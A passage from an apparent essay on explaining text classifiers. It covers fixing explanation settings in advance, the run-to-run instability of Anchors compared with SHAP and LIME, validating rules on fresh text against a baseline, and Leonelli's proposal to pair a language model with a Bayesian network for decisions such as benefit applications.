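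Providers should also fix their settings in advance. Otherwise, they can choose the settings that give the result they want, even if they publish those settings in full. For scores and rules, the settings to fix include at least the output explained, whether the method removes every occurrence of a word or only one, what replaces the removed words, the number of copies, the bandwidth or precision threshold, and the software version. Sarpong and Commey's protocol compares most of these choices. Hinns and colleagues recommend that organisations declare their random seeds beforehand and that regulators agree on standard procedures for each field.

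Repeated runs are especially important for Anchors. Lopardo and colleagues explained predictions of a random forest trained to detect hate speech, then ran each method ten more times on the same texts. The average Jaccard similarity with the first explanation was 1.00 for SHAP, 0.97 for LIME and 0.49 for Anchors. A moderator shown one anchor would often see different words on another run. Reporting every rule that appeared and how often would be better, since different rules may all be valid.

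Showing scores and rules together is useful for auditors and developers, because each can reveal information that the other leaves out. This recommendation is based on the mathematics and on cases like the two above. There is no good evidence that the combination helps ordinary users, and the combined display in Hase and Bansal's study gave no clear benefit. One explanation that answers a patient's question may be better for that patient, as long as someone independent has seen the other explanations.

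Before anyone applies a rule to other documents, they should test it on fresh text. This requires no labels, because the test checks only whether the model's prediction stays the same, not whether it is right. If the model assigns the class the rule predicts to all of 59 randomly chosen documents that contain the rule's words, one can be 95% confident that the rule holds for at least 95% of such documents. If a rule covers 12% of documents, finding 59 of them would take a collection of about 490.

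The result also needs a baseline. If a hospital's classifier marks 95% of letters as non-urgent, a rule for "non-urgent" that holds 95% of the time is no better than guessing "non-urgent" for every letter. Someone should also read the documents as well as count them. The rule {sepsis} would pass this test perfectly, but a reader would soon find a letter that says "no sign of sepsis" and see that the model marks it as urgent too.

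The most reliable way to settle a disagreement is to use a model that people can read. LIME and Anchors also disagree about linear classifiers, but the coefficients of those models show what each word contributed. The logistic models in *A Sea of Words* reached 85% to 88% accuracy on reviews, so it is worth measuring how much accuracy a more complex model adds on a given task. Even with a readable model, a long letter may contain a hundred small contributions that nobody can usefully summarise, but the disagreement is then about how to summarise known facts. Goethals and colleagues currently see no manipulation problem with models that are transparent by design, though they think the question deserves study.

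Leonelli objects that this advice comes too late for many institutions, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." That may be true of a system that has to understand free-form requests, but it is less convincing for sorting letters into two classes. Where a language model is necessary, the paper proposes using it to extract facts from the text, such as a benefit applicant's income and residency. A Bayesian network, which explicitly represents how the facts affect each other's probabilities, would then infer the result, and the language model would put it into words.

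An applicant could challenge a particular step in that network, which is an advantage over a list of words. But the language model can still misread the application, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into facts is the least certain part of the design. If the translation is wrong, someone will still have to find out which words caused the error.
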